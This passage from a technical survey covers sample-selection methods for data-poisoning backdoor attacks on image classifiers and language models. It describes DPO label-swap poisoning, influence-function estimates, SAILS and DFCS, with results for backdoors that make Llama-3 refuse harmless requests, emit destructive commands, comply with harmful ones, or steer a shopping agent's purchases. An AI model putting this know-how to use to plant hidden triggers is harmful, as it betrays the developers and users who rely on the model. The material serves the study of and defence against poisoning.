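The case for keeping typical images comes from an experiment on artificial data. Wei and colleagues trained a small network on two classes of 5,000 examples, each a list of 768 numbers, and used a trigger that replaced the last ten numbers. Examples closer to their class prototype tended to have more estimated influence on the triggered loss, but the experiment did not test attacks with typical and atypical examples separately. The result is consistent with the learned mask, which also selected images with distinctive features that were easy to recognise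 before poisoning. Clean-label attackers instead look for atypical members of the target class.

### How well IFS worked

Wei and colleagues compared IFS with random selection, FUS, representation distance and a method based on fine detail in the images. They tested on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-10, RAF-DB (photographs of faces, labelled with one of seven expressions) and ModelNet40 (three-dimensional shapes in 40 classes). The surrogate and the victim had different architectures, and each result is the average of three runs.

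At a poisoning rate of 1%, IFS had the highest ASR at every trigger strength tested, on all four datasets. It led by more than five points on ImageNet-10 with the patch at strength 2. At the poisoning rates tested, from 0.5% to 1.5%, IFS also had the highest ASR except on ImageNet-10 and RAF-DB at 0.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 0.5%, it led by more than three points.

IFS also made the attack more even across classes. With a very faint blended trigger on ImageNet-10, the ASR was 57.5% for IFS and 49.5% for FUS. IFS exceeded 50% on every class, while FUS reached no more than 30% on several.

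Wei and colleagues removed pruning and the separate thresholds in turn to see which parts of the method mattered. They used a blended trigger of moderate strength and a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Pruning | Separate thresholds | ASR on ImageNet-10 | ASR on RAF-DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.5% | 79.9% |
| No | Yes | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| Yes | No | 68.9% | 83.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 70.9% | 84.9% |

Influence alone did worst. Separate thresholds for each class added two or three points, so unequal selection explains only a modest part of the attack's strength here, though it may matter more with a fainter trigger. The learned mask already took equal shares from each class, but FUS and representation distance did not in this comparison, and equal shares might have improved them too.

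Pruning helped more than the thresholds, which is surprising because it was meant to save time, cutting scoring time to a tenth by removing 90% of the candidates. If the influence scores were accurate and effects were additive, searching the whole dataset could not do worse than searching a tenth of it, since the whole dataset includes the smaller pool. So either the scores were misleading for unusual images or the highest-scoring images worked badly together. Unusual images often have large gradients, so estimation errors could easily give some of them the highest scores.

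Training accounts for most of the remaining computation. Ten rounds of 70 epochs total 700 epochs on the image datasets, slightly more than FUS needed in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

### Choosing preference data for language models

Developers often train language models on preferences. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the model's starting point. An attacker who labels such data can append a trigger to the prompt and swap the labels, which teaches the model to prefer the harmful response when the trigger is present. This is a dirty-label attack because the preference serves as the label.

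In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested four ways of choosing which preference pairs to poison. They used three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about seven billion parameters, and 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness from Anthropic. Besides random selection, they tried the following methods, which all need a model trained on the clean data.

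- The DPO score is the margin by which the clean model prefers the chosen response to the rejected one.
- Gradient projection averages the gradients of all the pairs and selects the pairs whose gradients extend furthest in the average direction.
- Semantic clustering starts from pairs with high DPO scores, groups them by the meaning of their prompts and takes equal numbers from each group.

For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the DPO score is

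$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the trained model's probability for a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's, and $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model must stay to its starting point. The loss on a pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and swapping the labels changes it to $\log(1+e^{m})$. A pair with $m = 3$ therefore has a loss of 0.05 before the swap and 3.05 after it, while a pair with $m = 0$ has a loss of 0.69 both times. The attacker picks the pairs that the clean model finds easiest, because these become the hardest once the labels are reversed. This makes the DPO score a difficulty score for the poisoned pair, very similar to the learned mask's score for images.

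Pathmanathan and colleagues did not report an ASR. They asked GPT-4 to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how harmful the responses to 200 triggered prompts were. They also measured how much the trigger worsened the ratings given by a reward model, a separate model trained to rate responses. The table gives the results for Llama 2 after five epochs. Higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Poisoning rate | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, DPO score | Reward difference, random | Reward difference, DPO score |
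|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

By GPT-4's rating, poisoning the 0.5% of pairs (about 212) selected by DPO score was as harmful as poisoning a random 4%. By reward difference, the reduction in poisoned pairs was smaller but still large. At 0.1%, or about 43 pairs, selection made little difference. The ratings are noisy, since random selection scored half a point lower at 5% than at 4%.

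Gradient projection beat random selection but did worse than the much cheaper DPO score. Combining the two did not help at low poisoning rates. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the 5% of pairs with the highest DPO scores and used either the DPO score or gradient projection to reduce them to a smaller set. With Mistral after five epochs, the reward differences were:

| Final poisoning rate | DPO score only | DPO score, then gradient projection |
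|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.62 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 4.57 | 2.82 |
| 4% | 6.22 | 6.20 |

Gradient projection probably failed here because it compares each pair with the average gradient of the preference data rather than with the gradient of the loss on triggered prompts. The label swap causes another problem. In DPO, the size of a clean pair's gradient includes the factor $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.50 when $m = 0$ and only 0.05 when $m = 3$. Ranking by clean gradients therefore tends to reject the pairs that would have the largest gradients after the swap. These results are a reason for caution about using gradients from unpoisoned examples, but they provide little evidence about how well a true influence score would work.

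Semantic clustering made little difference. With ten clusters, the reward difference after five epochs changed from 1.62 to 1.73 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and from 4.57 to 4.35 at 1%. Clustering by prompt topic may not capture the variety that matters for learning a trigger.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is to remove the example, retrain the model and measure the change in loss. Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples, even though training had not fully converged.

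Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on networks of different sizes. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and compared their estimated ranking with the ranking from retraining. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

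| Network | Digits, hardest test image | CIFAR-10, hardest test image | CIFAR-10, test image with median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were generally worse for deeper networks. Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to higher curvature, which makes the approximation in step 3 of the derivation valid over a smaller distance. In a tiny network, where they could compute the Hessian exactly, increasing the width from 8 to 50 also made the estimates worse, lowering the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

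Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, had a strong but inconsistent effect. Training the tiny network without it lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, however, leaving it out raised the correlation for the hardest test image from 0.42 to 0.69. An attacker can't easily tell from a network's size or training settings how accurate the estimates will be.

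On ImageNet the correlation was below 0.15, but the retraining results were also unreliable. Removing one image from 1.2 million has a tiny effect, which ordinary training noise could hide. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, its loss on one test image changed by 0.68. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments and the ways researchers validate influence functions. They noted that the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

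Another limitation is that influence predicts changes in loss, while the attacker wants to raise the ASR, which depends only on whether the model produces the target. With two classes, raising the target's probability on a triggered input from 0.01 to 0.04 lowers the loss by 1.39 without changing the model's answer. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the loss by only 0.04 but makes the attack succeed. An example can therefore greatly reduce the average loss while barely increasing the ASR.

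### Doubts about language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested three influence methods on Llama 2 and Mistral: the plain gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf. The last two approximate the Hessian. The paper compared all three with representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations for them resemble those for the test prompt.

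One experiment tested whether the training example ranked as most influential for a triggered prompt had the same trigger as the prompt. The models had been fine-tuned on data containing backdoors with one, three or five different triggers.

| Model | Number of triggers | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1 | 72–73% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 3 | 33–52% | 100% |
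| Llama 2 | 5 | 26–43% | 100% |
| Mistral | 1 | 79–82% | 100% |
| Mistral | 3 | 31–39% | 100% |
| Mistral | 5 | 16–20% | 96% |

This test assumes that the most influential example must share the trigger. Examples with other triggers taught the same harmful behaviour, so some of them may have contributed. Representation similarity also has an advantage, because prompts that contain the same phrase naturally produce similar activations.

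In another experiment, Li and colleagues did retrain the models, fine-tuning them on examples that each method had selected for three ordinary tasks. For recognising emotions and transforming sentences, the examples chosen by representation similarity gave better results than those chosen by influence. For arithmetic problems, all the methods did about equally well.

One explanation Li and colleagues offer is that damping may overwhelm the Hessian when most of its directions have almost no curvature, which they argue happens in language models fine-tuned by adjusting a small set of added parameters. The influence score is then close to a constant multiple of the gradient dot product, as it would be in the two-parameter example if $\lambda$ were very large. This fits their results, in which LiSSA often scored almost the same as the plain dot product. They also point out that the formula assumes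 fine-tuning has converged, which is hard to tell.

Li and colleagues' third explanation, that changes in parameters do not reliably reflect changes in behaviour, is less convincing. They found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples moved its parameters by the same distance as fine-tuning on harmless ones (0.13), but the harmful examples changed the share of harmful requests it complied with by 91 percentage points and the harmless ones by 0.2. However, the influence formula multiplies the move by $g_{\text{test}}$, so the result depends on the move's direction as well as its length, and two moves of equal length can have completely different effects on the test loss.

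### Near-exact estimates

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) showed in *MAGIC* that much of the inaccuracy came from the approximations. Their method follows the effect of each example through the training run, without assuming that training has reached a minimum or inverting a Hessian.

Training is a series of small updates to the parameters. Giving an example more weight changes every update that uses it, and each change affects all later updates. MAGIC works backwards from the test loss of the finished model, computing how much the example's weight affected that loss through each update. It adds these effects to get the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to the example's weight.

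Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model and compared the actual loss with the predicted loss. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for TRAK and EK-FAC. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97 for MAGIC, while the other two methods did no better than guessing. So influence can be estimated accurately in a language model, at least under these conditions.

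MAGIC may also be fast enough for an attacker to use. Each quantity it predicts takes about three to five times as long as training the model, which came to 15 minutes on one graphics card for CIFAR-10. Predicting the loss on thousands of test images separately would be slow, but an attacker only needs to predict the average loss on triggered inputs. For a single quantity like this, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC.

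MAGIC's accuracy depends on knowing the training run, because it predicts the effect on one model trained from particular starting parameters with the data in a particular order. The attacker usually knows neither. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the predictions over several random seeds, which would estimate an example's typical effect but not its effect on the victim's own run. Pallakonda and colleagues' repeated runs showed that results can depend heavily on the seed.

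Training must also be smooth, meaning small changes in an example's weight have steady, predictable effects. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and measuring influence only after that, but a victim has no reason to train this way.

The predicted effect of removing a subset is the sum of its members' influences. On CIFAR-10, the effects of about 500 randomly chosen images were almost additive, but the predictions became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data. The effect of 500 poison images is harder to predict because the attacker selects them for their high scores, so they may be much more alike than random images, and because together they teach the model a behaviour that the clean data does not contain.

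## Choosing a set instead of ranking examples

Poisoned examples may overlap or reinforce each other, so their effects may not simply add. If we ignore interactions among three or more examples, the strength $R(S)$ of a poison set $S$, usually its ASR, is a constant $c$ plus an individual effect $a_i$ for each example and an interaction $b_{ij}$ for each pair. Two examples are redundant if $b_{ij}$ is negative, which makes their combined effect smaller than the sum of their individual effects, and complementary if $b_{ij}$ is positive.

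Suppose an attacker can poison two of three examples, whose individual effects are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.15, with $c = 0$. Examples 1 and 2 are redundant, 1 and 3 are slightly complementary, and 2 and 3 do not interact.

| Pair | Sum of individual effects | Interaction | $R(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.58 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

Ranking by individual effect selects examples 1 and 2, which make the weakest pair.

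Interactions can matter more in larger sets, because four examples form six pairs and nine examples form 36. Muhamed and colleagues proved that ranking can choose a poor set even when every individual effect is known exactly. A version of their construction with invented numbers has two groups of four examples. Each example in group A adds 0.10 to the group's strength and interacts with nothing. Each example in group B adds 0.09, but every pair within the group adds another 0.05. Ranking selects group A because its individual effects are larger, although its total strength is 0.40 and group B's is 0.66. The proof shows only that this can happen, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

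### Adding up influence scores

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether the sum of individual influences predicts the effect of removing a group of training examples. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Most groups had something in common, such as similar features or a large influence on the same test example. The rank correlation between the summed influence and the actual effect was 0.89 to 0.99, even though the sums were often far too small.

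These correlations probably overstate how well summed influence would work for an attacker, who compares sets of the same size. Removing a quarter of the data usually changes a model more than removing 0.25% does, so the range of group sizes would produce a high correlation by itself. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial datasets on which the sum had the wrong sign for some groups. They add that where the sum underestimates the effect of removing examples, it overestimates the effect of adding them, so a poison set will tend to have less effect than its summed influence suggests.

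Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied linear regression, where they could calculate every effect exactly. They proved that picking the examples with the largest individual effects can fail to find the set whose removal changes a prediction most. One cause is a cluster of similar examples. If the data contain $c$ identical copies of an example, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

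where $h$ is the example's leverage, which is higher when its inputs are unusual. With four copies and $h = 0.2$, the ratio is 16. Removing one copy changes little because the other three hold the model in place.

The pattern reverses for an attacker, who adds examples. The same algebra gives a ratio of $c(1+h)/(1+ch)$, with $h$ measured before the addition, so four copies have only 2.7 times the effect of one. In this simple model, copies of a poison example are always partly redundant.

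Hu and colleagues also tested an adaptive method that picks the example with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates the effects of the remaining examples and repeats. It beat a single ranking at every set size they tried, in regression, in classification and with a small neural network for handwritten digits. But the method never revises its first choice, so it can miss a set whose examples have a large effect only in combination.

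Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, added a correction for redundancy to the influence formula itself. Let $s_i$ be the influence score of example $i$ and $n$ the number of training examples. The estimated fall in the test loss from adding $i$ to a set $S$ is

$$\frac{s_i}{n} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j \in S} \kappa_{ij} - \frac{\kappa_{ii}}{2n^2}$$

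where $\kappa_{ij}$ is positive if examples $i$ and $j$ move the model in directions that affect the test loss in similar ways. The attacker would add the example with the largest value, update the sum and repeat. Because the terms $\kappa_{ij}$ count against an example that resembles those already chosen, the method favours variety without a separate rule for it.

For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues showed that two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if their labels differ. Every poisoned example in a backdoor attack has the target label, so similar ones should be redundant. This also supports the idea that FUS works better when the clean originals stay in the training data, since each has a different label from its poisoned copy.

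Their corrected estimate matched the results of retraining more closely than the plain sum did in six combinations of dataset and model. When they used it to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, it gave the best results on five of seven ordinary tasks, while standard influence did worse than random selection. None of these experiments involved a backdoor.

### Optimising the whole set through a kernel

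An earlier approach skipped individual scores. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\min_{X_p}\ L_{\text{backdoor}}\big(\hat\theta(X_p)\big), \qquad \hat\theta(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\ D \cup X_p)$$

The inner level trains the victim's model on the clean data $D$ and the poisoned images $X_p$. The outer level changes the poisoned images so that the trained model predicts the target class on triggered images and the correct class on clean ones.

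Solving this directly would mean retraining the network after every small change. Hayase and Oh replaced the network with a neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing the gradients of the network's output on them. With a kernel, training has an exact solution. If $K$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, $y$ their labels and $k(x)$ the similarities between them and a new input $x$, the prediction is

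$$f(x) = y^{\top} K^{-1} k(x)$$

The table includes every pair of poisoned images, so the prediction accounts for their interactions automatically.

The method first builds a set greedily, at each step adding the triggered image that most lowers the backdoor loss given the images already chosen. It then adjusts the pixels of all the images in the set together. In a test on two CIFAR-10 classes, trucks and deer, ten optimised images produced an ASR of 72.1%, compared with 21.3% for ten random images carrying the same trigger. Thirty optimised images reached 90.7%, about the same as 300 random ones.

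Without the pixel adjustments, the greedy starting set had an ASR of only 16.2%, no better than random images. The set still mattered as a starting point, since the ASR was 12.0% when the adjustments began from random noise. The experiment therefore supports designing a poison set as a whole, but gives little evidence for selecting existing images this way.

The kernel was also an imperfect approximation of the network. With a single poisoned image, the ASR was 85.2% on the kernel model and 11.0% on the real network. The computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the dataset multiplies it by eight.

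### Learning the strength of a set from trial runs

An attacker could instead train models on many poison sets and estimate the interactions from the results. Estimating each $b_{ij}$ separately is impractical, because a pool of 900 examples has 404,550 pairs and an attacker may manage only a few thousand training runs. Muhamed and colleagues' method, SAILS (Set-level Audit-Informed Iterative Learned Selection), avoids this by learning from the text of the examples, so that a trial of one set provides information about other sets with similar content.

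1. Draw 500 random poison sets, fine-tune a model on each together with the clean data, and measure the triggered loss, which is the model's error in producing the target on triggered prompts.
2. Train a scorer to predict this loss from the text of a whole set. The default scorer is DistilBERT, a small language model.
3. Propose 500,000 new sets and score them all, which takes about five minutes.
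4. Audit ten of them by fine-tuning a model on each. Eight have the best scores and two are random.
5. Add the results to the scorer's training data, retrain it and return to step 3 until the budget of training runs is used up.

The method returns the strongest set it has tested, so the scorer only has to rank at least one strong set high enough for an audit.

The scorer predicts triggered loss because the ASR provides too little information. For one backdoor, 82% of random sets had an ASR of exactly zero, so the ASR could not show which of them came close to working. The repeated audits matter because strong sets are rare. A sample of 500 random sets has only about a 1% chance of including any of the top ten out of 500,000, so a scorer trained only on random sets has almost no training examples like the sets it will recommend. Training it on audited sets raised the ASR by 3 to 8 points compared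 with using the same number of runs on random sets.

Muhamed and colleagues also derived a limit on what the attacker can lose by auditing only a shortlist. Let $\hat R(S)$ be the predicted strength of a set, $A$ the shortlist of sets with the highest predictions, $S_{\text{best}}$ the strongest set proposed and $S_{\text{out}}$ the strongest set audited. Then

$$R(S_{\text{best}}) - R(S_{\text{out}}) \;\le\; \big[R(S_{\text{best}}) - \hat R(S_{\text{best}})\big]_+ + \min_{S \in A}\big[\hat R(S) - R(S)\big]_+$$

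where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is at most the amount by which the scorer underestimates the best set, plus the smallest amount by which it overestimates any set on the shortlist.

For example, suppose the best proposed set has a strength of 0.80 but a prediction of 0.60, which keeps it off this shortlist:

| Audited set | Predicted strength | Actual strength | Overestimate |
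|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Z | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The bound is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. The attacker uses set Y and loses 0.12. The bad prediction for X does no harm because the audit exposes it.

The bound holds because every set on the shortlist has a prediction at least as high as $S_{\text{best}}$'s, so an audited set can be weaker than $S_{\text{best}}$ only if one of the two predictions is wrong. The bound assumes exact measurements and compares the result only with the proposed sets. A pool of 900 has 27 billion possible sets of four, so 500,000 random proposals may not include a very strong one.

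### How SAILS compared with ranking

The main tests planted three backdoors in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The trigger was meant to make the model refuse harmless requests, output a destructive command instead of an answer, or agree to harmful requests. The small-scale versions used four poisoned examples for the first backdoor, five for the second and two for the third, with 100 or 200 clean ones. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest number of poisoned examples at which the attack worked at all, so their finding that the ASR ranged from 3% to 80% when only the poison set changed applies to attacks near that minimum.

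The strongest influence baseline combined TRAK with the similarity between each candidate's internal activations and those for triggered prompts. In the next table, every method except the one in the first row could use 1,500 training runs. The influence method tested the 1,500 sets with the highest total scores and kept the best one.

| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
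| Random selection, average set | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Random selection, best set | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| TRAK with activations, best set | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The headline advantage of 30 points over influence methods comes from a comparison that gave those methods only ten runs each. With equal budgets, the advantage is 21 points. The SAILS figures also use whichever version of the search worked best for each backdoor. The lead does not depend on this choice, because the version in the numbered steps, which scores random sets, had ASRs of 67%, 88% and 62%, an average of 72%.

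An exhaustive greedy search did about as well as SAILS, averaging 78%. It builds the set one example at a time and trains a model for every possible addition, which takes 1,600 to 4,500 runs for these backdoors. SAILS reached 81% with 3,000 runs.

The best method depends on how many runs are available. On SmolLM-360M, a much smaller language model, TRAK reached 36% with ten runs, too few to train a scorer. Testing random sets overtook TRAK as the number of runs approached 100, but then levelled off at about 45%. SAILS reached 68% after about 370 runs, while TRAK reached only 54% after 1,500.

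### How much of the gain comes from interactions

In the greedy search for the refusal backdoor, the ASR was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. A steady fall in the loss could produce this jump even without strong complementarity between the examples, because the ASR rises only once the target becomes the most likely response.

Comparisons between sets of four are more informative. The four examples with the lowest triggered loss when tested individually gave an ASR of 49%, compared with 76% for the set built greedily. The individual effects were measured in real training runs, so poor estimates of them cannot explain the 27-point gap. Four copies of the best single example, which would have the highest total if individual scores were added up, gave an ASR of 0%.

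Interactions between examples only partly explain why influence methods did badly, because TRAK also ranked individual examples inaccurately. Muhamed and colleagues trained a separate model on each candidate and compared the results with TRAK's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for the command and −0.17 for compliance. For compliance, the examples TRAK ranked highest were among the worst.

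Comparing scorers can roughly separate the two problems. One scorer was a linear function of the average activations of the examples in a set. For sets of a fixed size, this is a sum of the examples' individual scores, so it cannot represent interactions. Another was a graph neural network designed to learn how pairs of examples interact. Muhamed and colleagues trained each scorer on about 500 random sets, had it rank 300 others, and measured the average triggered loss of the ten it ranked highest, where a lower loss means a stronger attack.

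| Choice of ten sets | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.861 | 0.364 | 0.602 |
| Linear scorer, no interactions | 0.322 | 0.224 | 0.426 |
| DistilBERT | 0.329 | 0.258 | 0.402 |
| Graph neural network | 0.314 | 0.234 | 0.402 |
| Ten best sets | 0.296 | 0.199 | 0.370 |

The linear scorer came close to the other scorers everywhere and beat them on the command backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with Muhamed and colleagues' view that individual scores fail because they miss the dominant interactions. Much of the advantage over TRAK seems to come from learning each example's contribution from real training runs, which improves the individual scores without accounting for interactions. The test may understate the effect of interactions, since 300 random sets include few of the exceptional combinations a longer search would find. The scorers that could represent interactions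 did better in the compliance test, where each set is a single pair.

The strongest sets also suggest that variety helps. The best set for refusal combined requests about astronomy, literature, language and current events. The best examples depended on the target. Refusal and the command shared a candidate pool and a trigger, but the ten examples most typical of strong refusal sets did not overlap with the ten most typical of strong command sets. Li and colleagues found a similar dependence in images, where a set chosen for one trigger did not always work with another.

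### Pushing a score too far

Expanding the candidate pool keeps every existing set available, so the best available attack cannot get weaker. Muhamed and colleagues expanded the pool for SmolLM from 900 to 50,000 examples and again tested the ten sets that TRAK ranked highest. The selected sets had higher TRAK scores than before, but their ASR fell from 36% to 16%. The ASR for SAILS rose from 60% to 68%.

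Random sets from both pools were equally strong, so the additional examples were no worse than the original ones. The problem was error in the score. Each candidate's score combines its real effect with an error, and the top of a long list mostly contains candidates with large errors in their favour. The errors at the top grow as the list gets longer. Researchers often call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimises for it.

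Editing the text of a poisoned example to raise its TRAK score also did not reliably raise the ASR. The score roughly doubled for all three Llama backdoors. The ASR rose from 38% to 69% for refusal but stayed between 9% and 13% for the other two.

A learned scorer is also vulnerable. When Muhamed and colleagues trained a text generator to write poison sets that a fixed scorer would rate highly, the ASR on SmolLM stalled at 28%. Retraining the scorer every five steps raised the ASR to 56%. Using real training runs as the reward raised it to 74%, the highest figure for SmolLM, but took about 6,500 runs. SAILS reduces this problem by measuring its final candidates directly.

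### Penalising similarity

A simpler remedy for redundancy is to keep the individual scores and add a diversity penalty. Muhamed and colleagues tested one that builds the set one example at a time and picks the example with the highest value of

$$(1-\lambda)\, s_i - \lambda \max_{j \in S} \cos(g_i, g_j)$$

where $s_i$ is the TRAK score, $g_i$ is the example's gradient and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda = 0.4$. A candidate with a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to an example already in the set has a value of 0.16. One with a score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 has a value of 0.34, so the attacker prefers it.

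In the full-scale version of the refusal test, which used nine poisoned examples, TRAK without the penalty had an ASR of 3% to 6%. The best penalty setting raised it to 76%, close to SAILS at 80%. Redundancy therefore explains most of TRAK's failure on this backdoor. On the command backdoor, TRAK's best result with the penalty was 49%, compared with 69% for SAILS.

Both penalised figures are the best from a range of $\lambda$ values and pool sizes. No single value was best throughout, and an attacker would need trial attacks to find the right setting. Setting $\lambda = 1$ ignores the scores and selects only for diversity. This made the refusal attack weaker than with TRAK alone, so examples can differ greatly from each other and still be poor at teaching the backdoor.

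### Larger runs, other models and limited access

A full-scale training run took about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics card, while a small run took three. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tested whether a scorer trained on about 1,500 small runs could choose sets for full-scale training, with only ten full-scale runs for the audits. The full-scale attacks used nine, nine and five poisoned examples, so the scorer had to score sets about twice as large as those in its training data.

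| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, average set | 20% | 29% | 34% |
| Random selection, best of 120 sets | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| TRAK, rescored after each choice | 48% | 43% | 56% |
| SAILS | 80% | 69% | 58% |

Testing 120 random sets at full scale takes about as much computing as the whole SAILS procedure, so it is the fairest comparison. SAILS beat this baseline by 10 to 22 points, but on compliance it beat TRAK by only two points.

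The selected sets worked less well on other models. Muhamed and colleagues took ten sets chosen for Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned nine other models on each, and compared the best result for each model with the best of ten random sets. The SAILS sets had the lower triggered loss on six of the nine models for refusal, six for compliance and four for the command. That is 16 wins out of 27, where chance would give 13 or 14, and some of the wins were tiny. Most of the advantage seems to be specific to the model used for the trial runs.

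An attacker can use SAILS without access to a model's internals, as long as they can have the model fine-tuned and see the results. In one test, Muhamed and colleagues used a commercial fine-tuning service to attack Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, by adding two poisoned examples to 200 clean ones. After 200 runs, SAILS had an ASR of 72%, versus 46% for the best of 200 random pairs and 16% for the average random pair. Repeating the training with another seed changed the result by about seven points.

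Two more tests used Qwen3-4B, a smaller open model. In the first, which involved translating requests into computer commands, SAILS reached an ASR of 67% after 1,200 runs, compared with 47% for the best random set. The second trained a shopping agent to buy a particular product whenever a user asked for sneakers. Most of 750 random pairs of poisoned examples failed completely, but the best reached 84%. SAILS found a pair that reached 91%, so the learned scorer added less here than the trial runs did.

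Choosing one small-scale set took about 76 hours on one graphics card and cost an estimated $75 to $150. Attacks on much larger models would cost more per run. Muhamed and colleagues did not test the selected sets against active defences. Their method optimises only the strength of the attack and does not require the examples to escape notice.

The training method also affects whether a backdoor survives extra clean data. The main experiments used full-batch training, in which every update uses all the training data and the same poison set always gives the same result. In that setting, doubling the clean data reduced the ASR to 0% for all three backdoors. Under mini-batch training, the usual practice, which uses a few examples per update, the same poison sets and the same doubled clean data gave an ASR of up to 71% with some random seeds. Someone who tested only with full-batch training would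 have wrongly concluded that extra clean data removes the backdoor.

### Spreading the poison across the pool

SAILS learns which sets work by training models on them. Distributional feature coverage sample selection (DFCS), by Yang and colleagues, needs no trial attacks. It is based on the idea that a small poison set should represent the whole candidate pool.

1. Run every image outside the target class through a pretrained network to obtain a list of features, scaled to length 1.
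2. Use K-means to sort the images into $B$ clusters, where $B$ is the poison budget.
3. In each cluster, poison the image nearest the centre.

The set contains no near-copies unless two clusters lie very close together. The selection does not depend on the trigger, so the attacker can reuse the same images with a different trigger.

The method aims for a low coverage error, the average squared distance from a candidate to the nearest selected image:

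$$\Delta_2(S) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P}\ \min_{s \in S} \lVert h_i - h_s \rVert^2$$

where $P$ is the candidate pool and $h_i$ is the feature list of image $i$. Yang and colleagues connect this error to training with an approximate argument. For a triggered test input $x$, let $\bar A_P(x)$ be the average effect of poisoning one image from the pool, estimated from gradients, and $\bar A_S(x)$ the average over the selected images. If similar images have similar effects, then

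$$\big|\bar A_P(x) - \bar A_S(x)\big| \;\le\; L\sqrt{\Delta_2(S)} + M\,\Gamma(S), \qquad \Gamma(S) = \sum_{s \in S}\left|w_s - \frac{1}{B}\right|$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of the pool closest to selected image $s$, $L$ limits how quickly effects change with distance, and $M$ limits the size of any one effect. The first term is the error from candidates that resemble no selected image. The second term arises because each selected image counts equally in training, however many candidates it represents. If one of two selected images represents 75% of the pool and the other 25%, then $\Gamma = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$.

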